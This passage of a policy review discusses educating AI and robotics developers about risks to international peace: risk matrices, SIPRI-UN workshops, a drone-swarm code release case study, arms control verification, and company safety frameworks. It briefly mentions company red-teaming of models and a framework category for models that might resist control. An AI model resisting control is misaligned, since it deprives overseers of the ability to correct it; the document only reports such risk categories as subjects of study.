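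*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) offers a simple matrix for the second step. Users rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them. A high score calls for drastic action, while a low one may require none. The user then accepts the risk, reduces it, avoids it by stopping or not publishing the work, or transfers it by alerting other people. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, sat on the project's advisory board.

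The matrix is easy to teach, but it is poorly suited to the kind of risk the course is about. Suppose one project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a conflict that kills a million people, and another has an even chance of injuring two. The expected toll is 100 deaths for the first and one injury for the second. The matrix would score the first 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and the second 3 and 1, so both would get an overall score of 3. Righetti and Boulanin's scale is also unclear about what a 3 means, since the grid labels it medium and the key puts it in the low band, where it may need no action.

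The slides go to the other extreme and say that accepting a risk is "unlikely" where peace and security are at stake. But almost any software could contribute to a conflict in some remote way, and a student who is never allowed to accept a remote risk can't finish anything. The most useful skill would be telling a serious risk from a negligible one. Neither tool helps much with that, though outside advice might.

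### Two days in Malmö

The first student workshop took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 16 and 17 November 2023, with 24 students from 17 countries. Negishi, a participant, lists its topics in *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*: how developing or spreading AI can create risks for peace, how to reduce those risks, what responsible innovation is, and some possible scenarios. These topics closely match the three sessions in the slides.

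Later workshops followed a similar plan. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes one in Tallinn in February 2024, with 18 students from 13 countries, and one in Lisbon that June, with 18 students from 11 countries. The students attended seminars and did exercises in which a red team devised ways to misuse a technology and a blue team tried to stop them. The Tallinn workshop also included live polls. Changing sides probably helps, because a developer who has tried to abuse a product has a better idea of what to protect.

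The groups were unusually international. The Tallinn workshop included students from China, India, Iran and Türkiye, and the Lisbon workshop included students from China, Germany and Syria. If these people later work for rival countries' companies, knowing each other might help, although nobody yet knows whether they will stay in touch.

However, the calls for applicants left out North America, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. INESC-ID's *Educational Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*, the call for Lisbon, and UNODA's call for a workshop in Brussels that November both invited students from universities in Europe, Africa, Asia, Oceania, the Middle East, and Central and South America. The organisers did hold a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025 with researchers, educators and students.

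The organisers of the Brussels workshop said they would choose students partly for their motivation. They paid for travel and accommodation, set no work outside the workshop and promised a UN certificate to everyone who completed it. This was a sensible way to attract busy students and try out teaching materials. But motivated volunteers are easier to teach, so a lecturer with 200 less motivated undergraduates is unlikely to get the same response.

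### Publishing software for a drone swarm

Boulanin and colleagues cite a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm as an example of research with obvious potential for misuse. Suppose a doctoral student has written software that lets thirty small drones search a forest together for a missing hiker. The student plans to publish a paper and post the code publicly on GitHub, along with instructions and the settings that worked in test flights.

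The student first maps the risk. An army or an armed group could use the same software to search for people to attack, or to send many drones at a target from different directions. Righetti and Boulanin consider swarming easier to misuse than surgical robotics, and working software easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. They also cite precedents: Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight control program, and the Islamic State group has used open-source drone software.

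A fault tree helps show how much the student's release would add to the risk. To attack a power station with a swarm, a group would need drones, explosives, radio links, people who can fly the drones, and software to coordinate them. The release would supply only the software. If the group could already download something just as good, the release would add little. If free programs only work with three or four drones and this one works with thirty, it might add a lot. The student probably knows better than any diplomat how the release compares with existing software, which is the strongest argument for involving developers.

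But the student also has to decide what counts as misuse. Boulanin and colleagues define it as a deliberate use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful, so two students with different politics could reach opposite conclusions about the same army. Righetti and Boulanin write that military use isn't necessarily misuse, and many Europeans are glad that Ukraine can adapt civilian drones to defend itself. But Ukraine's enemies can also use publicly released software, so anyone who wants to arm only one side has to control who gets it.

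Next, the student rates the risk, giving severity a 3 because a swarm attack could kill many people. Likelihood gets a 2 for the complete, documented software, for a total of 6. A paper without flight-ready code would take much more skill to exploit, so its likelihood might be 1 and its total 3. These numbers are rough guesses, but they show that most of the risk comes from the form of the release, not the idea.

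The student also considers that rescue teams could use the software and that other researchers need enough detail to check the results. Abandoning the project would prevent both, so the student changes the release instead.

| Part of the work | Original plan | Revised plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Everything, including flight settings | The method and results, without the most sensitive settings | A skilled team could work out the settings |
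| Simulation code | Public | Public | Somebody could adapt it to real drones |
| Flight code | Public | For identified researchers and rescue services who state their purpose | Recipients could lie or pass it on |
| Licence | Any use | No use in weapons | An armed group would ignore it |
| Timing | All at once | Simulation first, flight code after a period of monitoring | Rival groups may publish sooner |

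These changes are all versions of measures that Righetti and Boulanin recommend. They also suggest technical limits, such as geofencing, which stops a drone from entering certain areas. If the code is public, any programmer could delete such a limit in minutes. Withholding the flight code is a stronger protection because people can't edit it without a copy. It is also easier to release code later than to recall it after strangers have copied it.

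The revised release would probably stop a small group with little technical skill, and it might delay a more capable one. It would hardly affect a major army, which can hire its own engineers. But under the restrictions, a rescue service in a poor country may find it harder to prove its identity than a well-connected laboratory does, and reviewers would need private access to the flight code to check the results.

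Finally, the student passes on the remaining risk. The course distinguishes horizontal transfer, to colleagues and other researchers, from vertical transfer, to an institution or a government. The student could ask the university's review board for advice and tell the export control office about the flight code. Kolja Brockmann points out in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, from the same UN blog series that Righetti and Boulanin wrote for, that export compliance staff already know how to judge whether a customer might misuse a technology or divert it to someone else, but that people who train AI practitioners rarely draw on this experience.

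The swarm could also fail without anyone misusing it. If a software fault sent thirty drones across a tense border during a rescue exercise, the neighbouring country might fire on them before anyone could explain the mistake. The student could make the drones land when they lose contact, broadcast who owns them and keep flight records that an outsider could check. These features would help a government show that an intrusion was accidental, and the student could include them in every version of the software without restricting anyone's access.

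### Compulsory courses and people to teach them

Boulanin, Chatila and their co-authors argued in the 2024 IEEE Spectrum article that universities should require students to take such training. They also wanted continuing education for people already working in AI, money to hire and train dedicated teaching staff, and closer contact between developers and policymakers.

The project's own slides illustrate the case for continuing education. Their examples of regulation include President Biden's executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A student who learned the rules in 2024 and did not review them later would have an outdated understanding of American policy.

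Righetti and Boulanin want lecturers to discuss misuse and cybersecurity within core technical courses, for example while students are designing a robot for a particular job. They think separate ethics classes can seem unrelated to engineering. In the UN blog series, Leonard Günzel, an underwater robotics engineer who also helped with the project, recalls getting as far as a master's degree without a compulsory ethics course. He proposes compulsory ethics seminars at every level, taught by scholars from engineering departments.

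These two proposals would suit different material. A robotics lecturer can explain in ten minutes why published flight code is riskier than a published theorem. Few robotics lecturers or engineering ethicists could lead a good discussion of how a foreign ministry would interpret an unexplained drone. That is a reason to invite someone from an international relations department for an afternoon, which costs much less than a new course.

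Training teachers would also reach more people than training students directly. UNODA says the project aims to prepare people to train others. The workshops in Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon had 60 students in total, fewer than one lecturer with a class of 100 would reach in a year.

Developers and policymakers need to be able to reach each other. At a UN event in October 2024, Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory said that many researchers don't know that people working on governance want their help. The organisers tried to address this at the New York meeting, where educators and researchers spent the second day with UN officials and the chair of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. A single meeting creates only a few contacts, though, and developers need someone they can reach when they discover a problem, even at a weekend.

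The proposal also goes beyond teaching. Righetti and Boulanin want research funders to require risk assessments, journals to count good assessments as scholarly contributions, and roboticists to agree on uses they won't support. They also suggest screening papers for risks before publication, as the main preprint servers for biology and medicine already do. These measures would affect researchers who never took the course. Some would probably change behaviour more than the course would, because a funder's form is harder to ignore than a seminar, although people can fill in forms without thinking.

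### Researchers as arms controllers

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, give AI researchers a more ambitious role. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that diplomats can't negotiate useful limits on military AI without new technical tools, and that AI researchers have to help invent them.

Their argument depends on verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. They give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside but had different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. There is no comparable test for an AI model. Even an inspector with a complete copy of a model couldn't prove that it would never recommend an attack.

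Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military system, such as its code, training data or activity logs, a state could show inspectors without revealing its secrets. They also propose measuring how much computing power states use for military AI. This would help only if more computing power means more danger, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. They also suggest that states may want their enemies to keep people in charge of weapons, because a hostile officer may still be safer than a machine without compassion.

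The SIPRI–UN project would teach many civilian developers a little about security. This plan instead needs a small group of researchers to study it in depth, and Fujimoto and Benz advise them to learn how arms control experts think about agreements, stability, verification and deterrence. Finding a few dozen such people seems much easier than changing the curriculum of every computer science department.

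But their work would help only if governments used it. The drone student can restrict a release without any state's permission, but even the best verification tool is useless if no state will let inspectors in. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the problem. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. States have never agreed on a formal way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because much biological research is dual-use and many private laboratories do it. Military AI would probably be even harder to verify, since software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures as another option.

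They also discuss critics who think arms control can do harm. An inspection may reveal a weakness that an enemy can exploit, and an agreement may upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace. They answer that the risks of military AI make some compromise necessary, and that if a treaty is too dangerous for now, states should proceed cautiously and keep talking. This doesn't really refute the critics, but it makes a case for doing the research before anyone needs it.

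Some of that research could also be useful after a civilian accident. A government that blames an intrusion on a company's mistake needs records that a suspicious rival will believe, and logs designed for arms inspectors might provide them. However, Fujimoto and Benz repeat the popular story that Stanislav Petrov prevented a Soviet nuclear launch in 1983 by breaking procedure. Podvig's research gives good reason to doubt that story, and engineers who learn about security from such stories may overestimate how much depends on one person's bravery.

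### Obstacles

Most degree programmes are already full. Günzel watched one go through accreditation, in which an outside body approves a degree, and saw how much pressure the teaching staff were under. Employers ask for new skills every year, and students still need mathematics and physics. A compulsory course on peace and security would have to replace existing material, and its supporters rarely specify what they would remove.

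In some countries, universities need a ministry's approval to change their curricula. Approval can take years, while AI models change every few months. Righetti and Boulanin think individuals and universities could introduce their version fairly easily, without national or international coordination. That is probably true of a lecturer who adds an hour on misuse to an existing course, but much less plausible for a compulsory course in every degree.

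There are also few people to teach it. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn among the universities that have tried to include ethics and responsible innovation, but describe them as exceptions. They add that supporting materials from civil society are mostly in English and rarely discuss international security beyond subjects like weapons of mass destruction. The handbook and slides help fill this gap, but a lecturer who has only read the slides will struggle to answer difficult questions from students.

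The students may not want the course either. Günzel cites research by the sociologist Erin Cech, who found that engineering students at American universities became less concerned about public welfare during their degrees. Other research suggests that many dislike the humanities and start ethics courses with a bias against them. A badly taught compulsory course could confirm their view that the subject is a waste of time.

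Governments are sending mixed signals. The EU funded this project to prevent hostile use of civilian technology, but since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission has proposed opening its main research programme to dual-use projects from 2028. Germany has begun to reconsider rules that keep some universities out of military research. A student could reasonably conclude that military use is now welcome if it benefits the right side.

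Career incentives may be the hardest obstacle. Universities promote researchers for publications, and Boulanin and colleagues found that they give no credit for work on preventing misuse. The drone student who spends two months on a risk assessment and withholds the flight code will probably get fewer citations than a rival who posts everything. Boulanin and colleagues suggest offering prizes and making responsible practice a criterion for promotion. Until hiring committees reward such practice, a supervisor who cares about the student's future has a good reason to advise publishing first.

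## Studies of whether developers can foresee harm and whether teaching changes conduct

Boulanin and colleagues believe that AI developers could prevent or reduce most of the risks to peace by practising responsible innovation systematically. This requires developers to be able to foresee harm, and training to change what they do about it. Researchers have studied both questions with computer scientists and students, though mostly for harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Developers name more dangers when prompted to look for them, but there is hardly any evidence that a course changes how they behave at work months later.

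### Predicting an event and recognising a risk

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and compared them with what happened in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As a group, the experts were barely more accurate than a method that gives every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Specialists were hardly better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. A two-day workshop won't enable a robotics student to predict a crisis a few years ahead if these experts can't do so reliably.

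Tetlock later found that people can improve at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 he helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training in techniques such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Each year, they scored about 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers.

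The scores measure the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² = 0.09. A 10% improvement is roughly equivalent to giving such an event a 62% chance instead of 60%, which is a small gain but a good one for an hour of training.

The volunteers also had an advantage that developers lack, because the organisers wrote the questions. A question such as "Will North Korea launch a missile before 1 May?" has a definite answer, and the forecaster only has to supply a probability. A developer has to think of the question, and may never find out whether the answer was right.

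However, a developer usually needs only to recognise a class of risk rather than predict a particular event. The student with the drone swarm software needs to see that software for steering thirty search drones could also steer thirty armed ones, but doesn't have to know which armed group will use it, or when. Similarly, engineers can judge that a bridge would collapse in an earthquake without knowing when one will come.

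Developers may not consider how their work could be misused unless somebody asks them to. The researchers whose drug discovery model generated 40,000 toxic molecules had worked with such models for years. By their own account, they had never thought about misuse until a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak about it at a conference. Their expertise made the question easy to answer once they were asked.

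### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required each paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers gave little guidance, and told researchers with very theoretical papers that they could mark the statement as not applicable.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers overall, in a quarter of those on theory, and in only 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, but other researchers who read the statements noticed that some authors left out the negative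 effects.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 statements closely and sorted their contents into themes. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and misinformation and other effects on the media in 6%. War and relations between states were not among the themes. One statement they quote does warn that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". The warning is true, but it applies equally to every paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about that particular paper.

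These results probably understate what the researchers could have foreseen. In a survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked outsiders for help. The conference announced the requirement when much of the research was well advanced, and researchers gained nothing by writing a careful statement. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

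*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Eighteen had already seen their own work have unintended effects, so inexperience doesn't explain this. One had released a demonstration that was expected to attract little notice, but the public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its faults.

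Several of the researchers left it to others to consider potential harms. Some trusted the boards that approve research on human subjects, although US rules forbid those boards to consider effects on society at large. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors, while some professors assumed that students had learned to consider harms in ethics courses. One participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had not anticipated this but accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Asking why the funder wanted the work might have revealed this use sooner than trying to imagine the consequences.

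Twenty people can't represent a whole field. But all of them admitted to neglecting something they call important, which is fairly convincing because interviewees usually try to look conscientious.

### What OpenAI prepared for and what it met

The longest NeurIPS statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so its expectations can be compared with how people used the model.

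OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content, and later for malware written with Codex, its programming model. The misuse it stopped included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

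OpenAI also misjudged how political deception would work. Past propagandists had written long articles by hand, so the company limited the length of text customers could generate. In a trial, however, the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

The dangers it had prepared for did occur. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation that probably originated in Russia, and a group of Chinese-language accounts used to seek help with phishing and malware. Carrier Management (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

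OpenAI therefore recognised the right classes of risk but was wrong about their form and about how common other kinds of misuse would be. This supports teaching developers about political misuse, since a company that had prepared only for spam would have been poorly prepared by 2025. Developers also need to keep watching a product after release, since OpenAI's careful research beforehand had not prepared it for the medical spam. The comparison is limited because OpenAI can count only the misuse it detects. A careless spammer is probably easier to catch than an intelligence service, so some political misuse may have gone unnoticed in the early years.

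### Tools and stories that prompt developers

If people overlook dangers because nobody asks about them, software could prompt them to look. Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It reads the instructions, finds news reports of related AI incidents, and suggests who might use the application, who might be harmed and how. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects abusive text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

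People who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The group with the written guide named slightly fewer than it had in the first. All three groups had practised, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains. The result is discouraging for the small companies that asked the SIPRI–UN project for checklists, because the guide combined questions with lists of harms. But the guide was long and tiring to use, so a two-page checklist might do better.

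On average, raters judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the ones people had already thought of. But the seven raters, who all had experience with responsible AI, hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Even specialists, then, may not agree on which foreseeable harms matter.

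Many developers would not use a tool for assessing harm. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates for assessing harm. Most data scientists ignored the templates. One team filled them in after the work was done, and only to show clients that it had complied.

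Nahar and colleagues then tried to get such people's attention with surprising stories about systems like their own. In one, maintenance software learns that hardly anybody uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until a disabled employee is trapped in it for hours. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm.

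Vivid stories can also make rare events seem common. Neither study could check whether the harms people listed would happen, so a longer list may just contain more false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 products would cause serious trouble between states. Before a course, developers flag 3 of those 5 and 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Afterwards, they flag 4 of the 5 and 29 of the 95. They catch one more dangerous product and raise 19 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm takes an afternoon to resolve, but not if it stops a useful medical tool.

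### Codes of ethics and ethics lessons

In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, was updating its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code affects decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas. About half the participants, chosen at random, first read the code and were told that their imaginary employer's culture was based on it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma.

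One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. With groups this small, the true effect of seeing the code could be anywhere from a fall in willingness of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. It also tested only a few minutes with a document, which is much less than a course.

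None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, while some of the others would. Knowing about a real case may have influenced them more than the code of ethics did. But the researchers did not choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. At Volkswagen, engineers had raised objections with their managers but had not gone to the authorities.

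Universities have mostly tried adding one or two ethics lessons to existing technical courses. Early evaluations mainly measured whether students liked the lessons. In Harvard's pilot programme, described in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), more than 80% of students in every course agreed the lessons were interesting.

For *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), Kopec, Magnani and colleagues surveyed students at Northeastern University before and after lessons in values analysis. Most courses had two 100-minute sessions. In one course, students then analysed the values at stake in an application, and the suggested topics included autonomous weapons. After exclusions, 189 pairs of surveys remained from 431 students.

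On a five-point scale, agreement that technology design involves value judgements at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that whatever the law permits is morally acceptable fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose only from 4.57 to 4.65, partly because nearly two thirds of students had already given the highest answer. Kopec and colleagues also asked how confident students had been, before university, about their choice of subject, which no lesson could affect. The average answer to that question also rose by 0.08, so the rise in agreement about moral implications was no larger than the noise, though the other two changes were larger.

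The students also said afterwards that the lessons had motivated them to deal with ethical problems in their careers, with an average agreement of 4.03. Most of them hadn't started their careers, so they were reporting an intention.

In a newer trial, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026, *Ethics Training Agents*) had 45 science and engineering undergraduates discuss a technology for about 75 minutes with each other and with several language models that argued from different ethical positions. Each student played somebody the technology might affect and wrote a review from that person's point of view. Seo and colleagues report a positive influence on ethical sensitivity, the ability to notice a moral problem. But the students had just spent the whole session on ethics and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. The format would still suit peace and security, because a lecturer could include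 a foreign ministry among the roles.

| Study | Result | Kind of effect | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | Forecasts 6–11% more accurate | Skill | About a year |
| Wang and colleagues | Two or three more harms named | Knowledge | Same session |
| Nahar and colleagues | More time spent, wider range of harms | Attention and knowledge | During the exercise |
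| McNamara and colleagues | No detectable difference | Intended conduct | Same questionnaire |
| Kopec and colleagues | Small shifts in attitude | Attitudes | Up to two weeks after the last class |
| Seo and colleagues | Positive influence on ethical sensitivity | Awareness | Straight after one session |

None of these studies observed what developers did in their own work. The only one that lasted longer than a few weeks tested volunteer forecasters, whose training concerned world politics but who were not developing a product they could change.

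### What biology and chemistry measured

Biologists and chemists have discussed misuse with arms control experts for much longer than AI developers have. Their experience shows that recommendations can be slow to reach classrooms. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, came into force in 1975. In 1986 its members agreed that textbooks and scientific courses should cover the ban.

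Almost twenty years later, the sociologist Brian Rappert and the biosecurity specialist Malcolm Dando began holding seminars for life scientists in British universities. They presented real cases, such as an Australian experiment that unexpectedly produced a far deadlier mousepox virus, and asked whether researchers should do or publish such work. They found little evidence that participants knew the treaty, saw biological weapons as a serious threat or thought that research like theirs added to it. They later held seminars in more than a dozen countries. In a 2008 survey of 57 European universities, Giulio Mancini and James Revill found only three with a course unit specifically on biosecurity.

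The seminars measured participants' awareness and probably raised it at the time. They did not establish whether participants later designed an experiment differently or withheld a result. The convention's members have discussed education several times, including at a 2008 meeting partly devoted to it, but they have mainly reported activities, such as courses held and codes adopted.

A 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science came closer to measuring conduct. About 15% of the life scientists who responded said they had changed their work because of worries about misuse, for instance by avoiding a project or collaboration. This is encouraging because no rule required these changes. But only about a fifth of the 10,000 scientists invited took part, those who were worried may have been more likely to reply, and the survey didn't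 test whether education caused the changes.

In 2015, chemistry practitioners from 24 countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Under these voluntary guidelines, chemists should, among other things, teach others about misuse and raise concerns about it. Professional societies have used the guidelines to write their own codes, but nobody seems to have compared the conduct of chemists who studied them with that of chemists who did not.

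Such a comparison would be hard to make now. National laws make work on chemical weapons a crime, and international inspectors visit chemical plants, so the small number of chemists who make weapons isn't enough to show that education works. The Soviet case also shows that knowledge alone doesn't always prevent weapons work. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly employed thousands of people to work on biological weapons. Its senior scientists knew what they were making, though some believed that the United States was doing the same.

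The developer's task is also harder in AI than in biology. Righetti and Boulanin argue that open robotics research is more likely to be misused than nuclear or biological research, because misusing it takes far fewer resources. A few careful laboratories can keep a dangerous virus out of circulation, but programmers who withhold drone software can't keep it from spreading if others publish something similar.

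### A trial that would test the proposal

No published study has tested whether teaching AI developers about geopolitical consequences changes what they foresee or what they do. The SIPRI–UN workshops produced teaching materials but did not include a comparison between attendees and similar people who had not attended. A proper trial would be difficult but possible.

Researchers could recruit teams at companies and universities that expected to release an AI product or a substantial piece of code within a year, and assign whole teams at random, because people who have taken a course talk to colleagues who haven't. Some teams would take a course on peace and security, and others a general AI ethics course of the same length, to show whether the subject matters. Another group would take no course but would need an outside reviewer's approval before release, to test an alternative to teaching.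 The courses could be short. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes eleven three-hour pilot sessions, one of them with 15 AI researchers and engineers in Serbia.

To measure foresight, the researchers would show participants descriptions of real products, with the names removed, before the course and again a year later. Only some of the products would be ones that had caused trouble between states. Participants would say which products worried them, why and how much. The harmless products are essential because without them, a course that taught people to worry about everything would get a perfect score.

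Conduct is harder to measure. Assessors who didn't know which course a team had taken could examine what it released and look for restrictions on risky features, records that an outsider could check, or a request for advice. They might also find evidence of conduct in ordinary working files. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) studied 40,079 files in which developers instruct AI coding agents, and found statements related to ethics in 39%. Most of the statements concerned the people working on the software rather than society, so assessors would have to read them as well as count them.

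The researchers could also stage an incident some months after the course. With the organisation's consent, but without warning the team, they could report that the team's system had broken into a foreign company's network, then time how long the team took to tell somebody who could alert the government. Prompt reporting is one of the few things a civilian developer can do to calm a crisis. The researchers would need to record cases in which a manager overruled the team, because otherwise a developer who saw the danger but lacked the power to act would look like one who missed it.

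The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of teams that took the general ethics course made a risky release safer, and the peace and security course raised this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. If the course raised the figure only to 30%, they would need about 290 in each group. No trial of a realistic size could show that a course had prevented a war, because wars between states are far too rare.

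A cheaper version could start with the next student workshops. Instead of choosing the most motivated applicants, as they do now, organisers could list suitable applicants, allocate places by lot, and give everyone on the list the same test a year later. Four workshops of about 20 students each would train about 80 students. For comparison, at least 80 other suitable applicants would have to miss out and agree to take the test.

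## Practices in companies and universities

The largest AI companies employ people to look for dangerous uses of their models, and several have published the rules those people work under. The rules cover weapons, hacking and influence operations in some detail but barely cover how a foreign government might interpret an accident, which could determine whether it becomes a crisis.

### Tests, limits and monitoring

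Companies test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, partly with benchmarks. Specialists in fields such as virology write a large set of questions with known answers, and a program grades the model's replies. The questions range from undergraduate material to published work that only experts know. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the model may have seen the questions during training, and that a good score doesn't show how deep its knowledge goes. Some subjects also involve state secrets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

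Companies also have experts attack the model as a malicious user would. This can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions misses, but the results depend on the testers. OpenAI found that the people who tested GPT-4 varied in creativity and motivation. Experts with a security clearance may know what to look for but not be allowed to use that knowledge.

After testing, companies restrict what users can do. They filter requests and answers, check identities, block access from some locations, and cut off customers who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed its own methods of detecting when someone has mounted a weapon on one. But filters often block harmless requests, as Hugging Face's investigators found.

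Companies watch for misuse and publish threat reports, which have informed the public of several state-linked hacking campaigns. These reports help other companies recognise an attacker, but in some of them the company also publicly accuses a foreign government. A foreign ministry would normally consider the diplomatic consequences before making such an accusation, but a company's security team has less reason to do so.

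The experts whom SIPRI consulted were most worried about political misuse, but OpenAI tests for it less before release than for hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it covers, and the 2026 document calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring works better than advance testing here, which is reasonable because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that a laboratory can't easily reproduce. But monitoring works only once an operation is under way, and it doesn't work on a model that people have downloaded.

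### States in the safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what protections each one requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, is the framework most explicit about states. It has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model passes this threshold make a strong case that even users backed by "top-tier states" could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

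In November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, basing the statement on what it expects from future models. A rival government could take this to mean that the United States is about to pull far ahead, which is the fear behind theories of preventive war. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse threats, safeguards and competitors' models, but not how governments might react to such an announcement.

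OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions biological terrorism by non-state groups and the hacking of military systems. Its 2026 framework covers election interference without specifying who might be behind it. Under the 2026 framework, staff respond to an incident by finding the cause, assessing the impact and checking whether the law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable. That last step could include contacting a foreign government, but OpenAI doesn't mention this.

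Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist control. It defines these dangers mainly by the harm they could cause and the attacker's resources, not by whether the attacker works for a state.

SIPRI's November 2025 list of twelve company frameworks includes none from China. The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework analyses each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. An assessor could name a foreign state as the source.

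| Developer | Treatment of states | How another government might read a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names state-backed users and the balance of power | Not among the required risk analyses |
| OpenAI | Covers influence operations and, in the 2025 document, attacks on military systems | Not part of the incident process |
| Google DeepMind | Defines attackers mainly by resources | Not among the risk categories |
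| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Can include a state as a threat source | Not among the risk categories |

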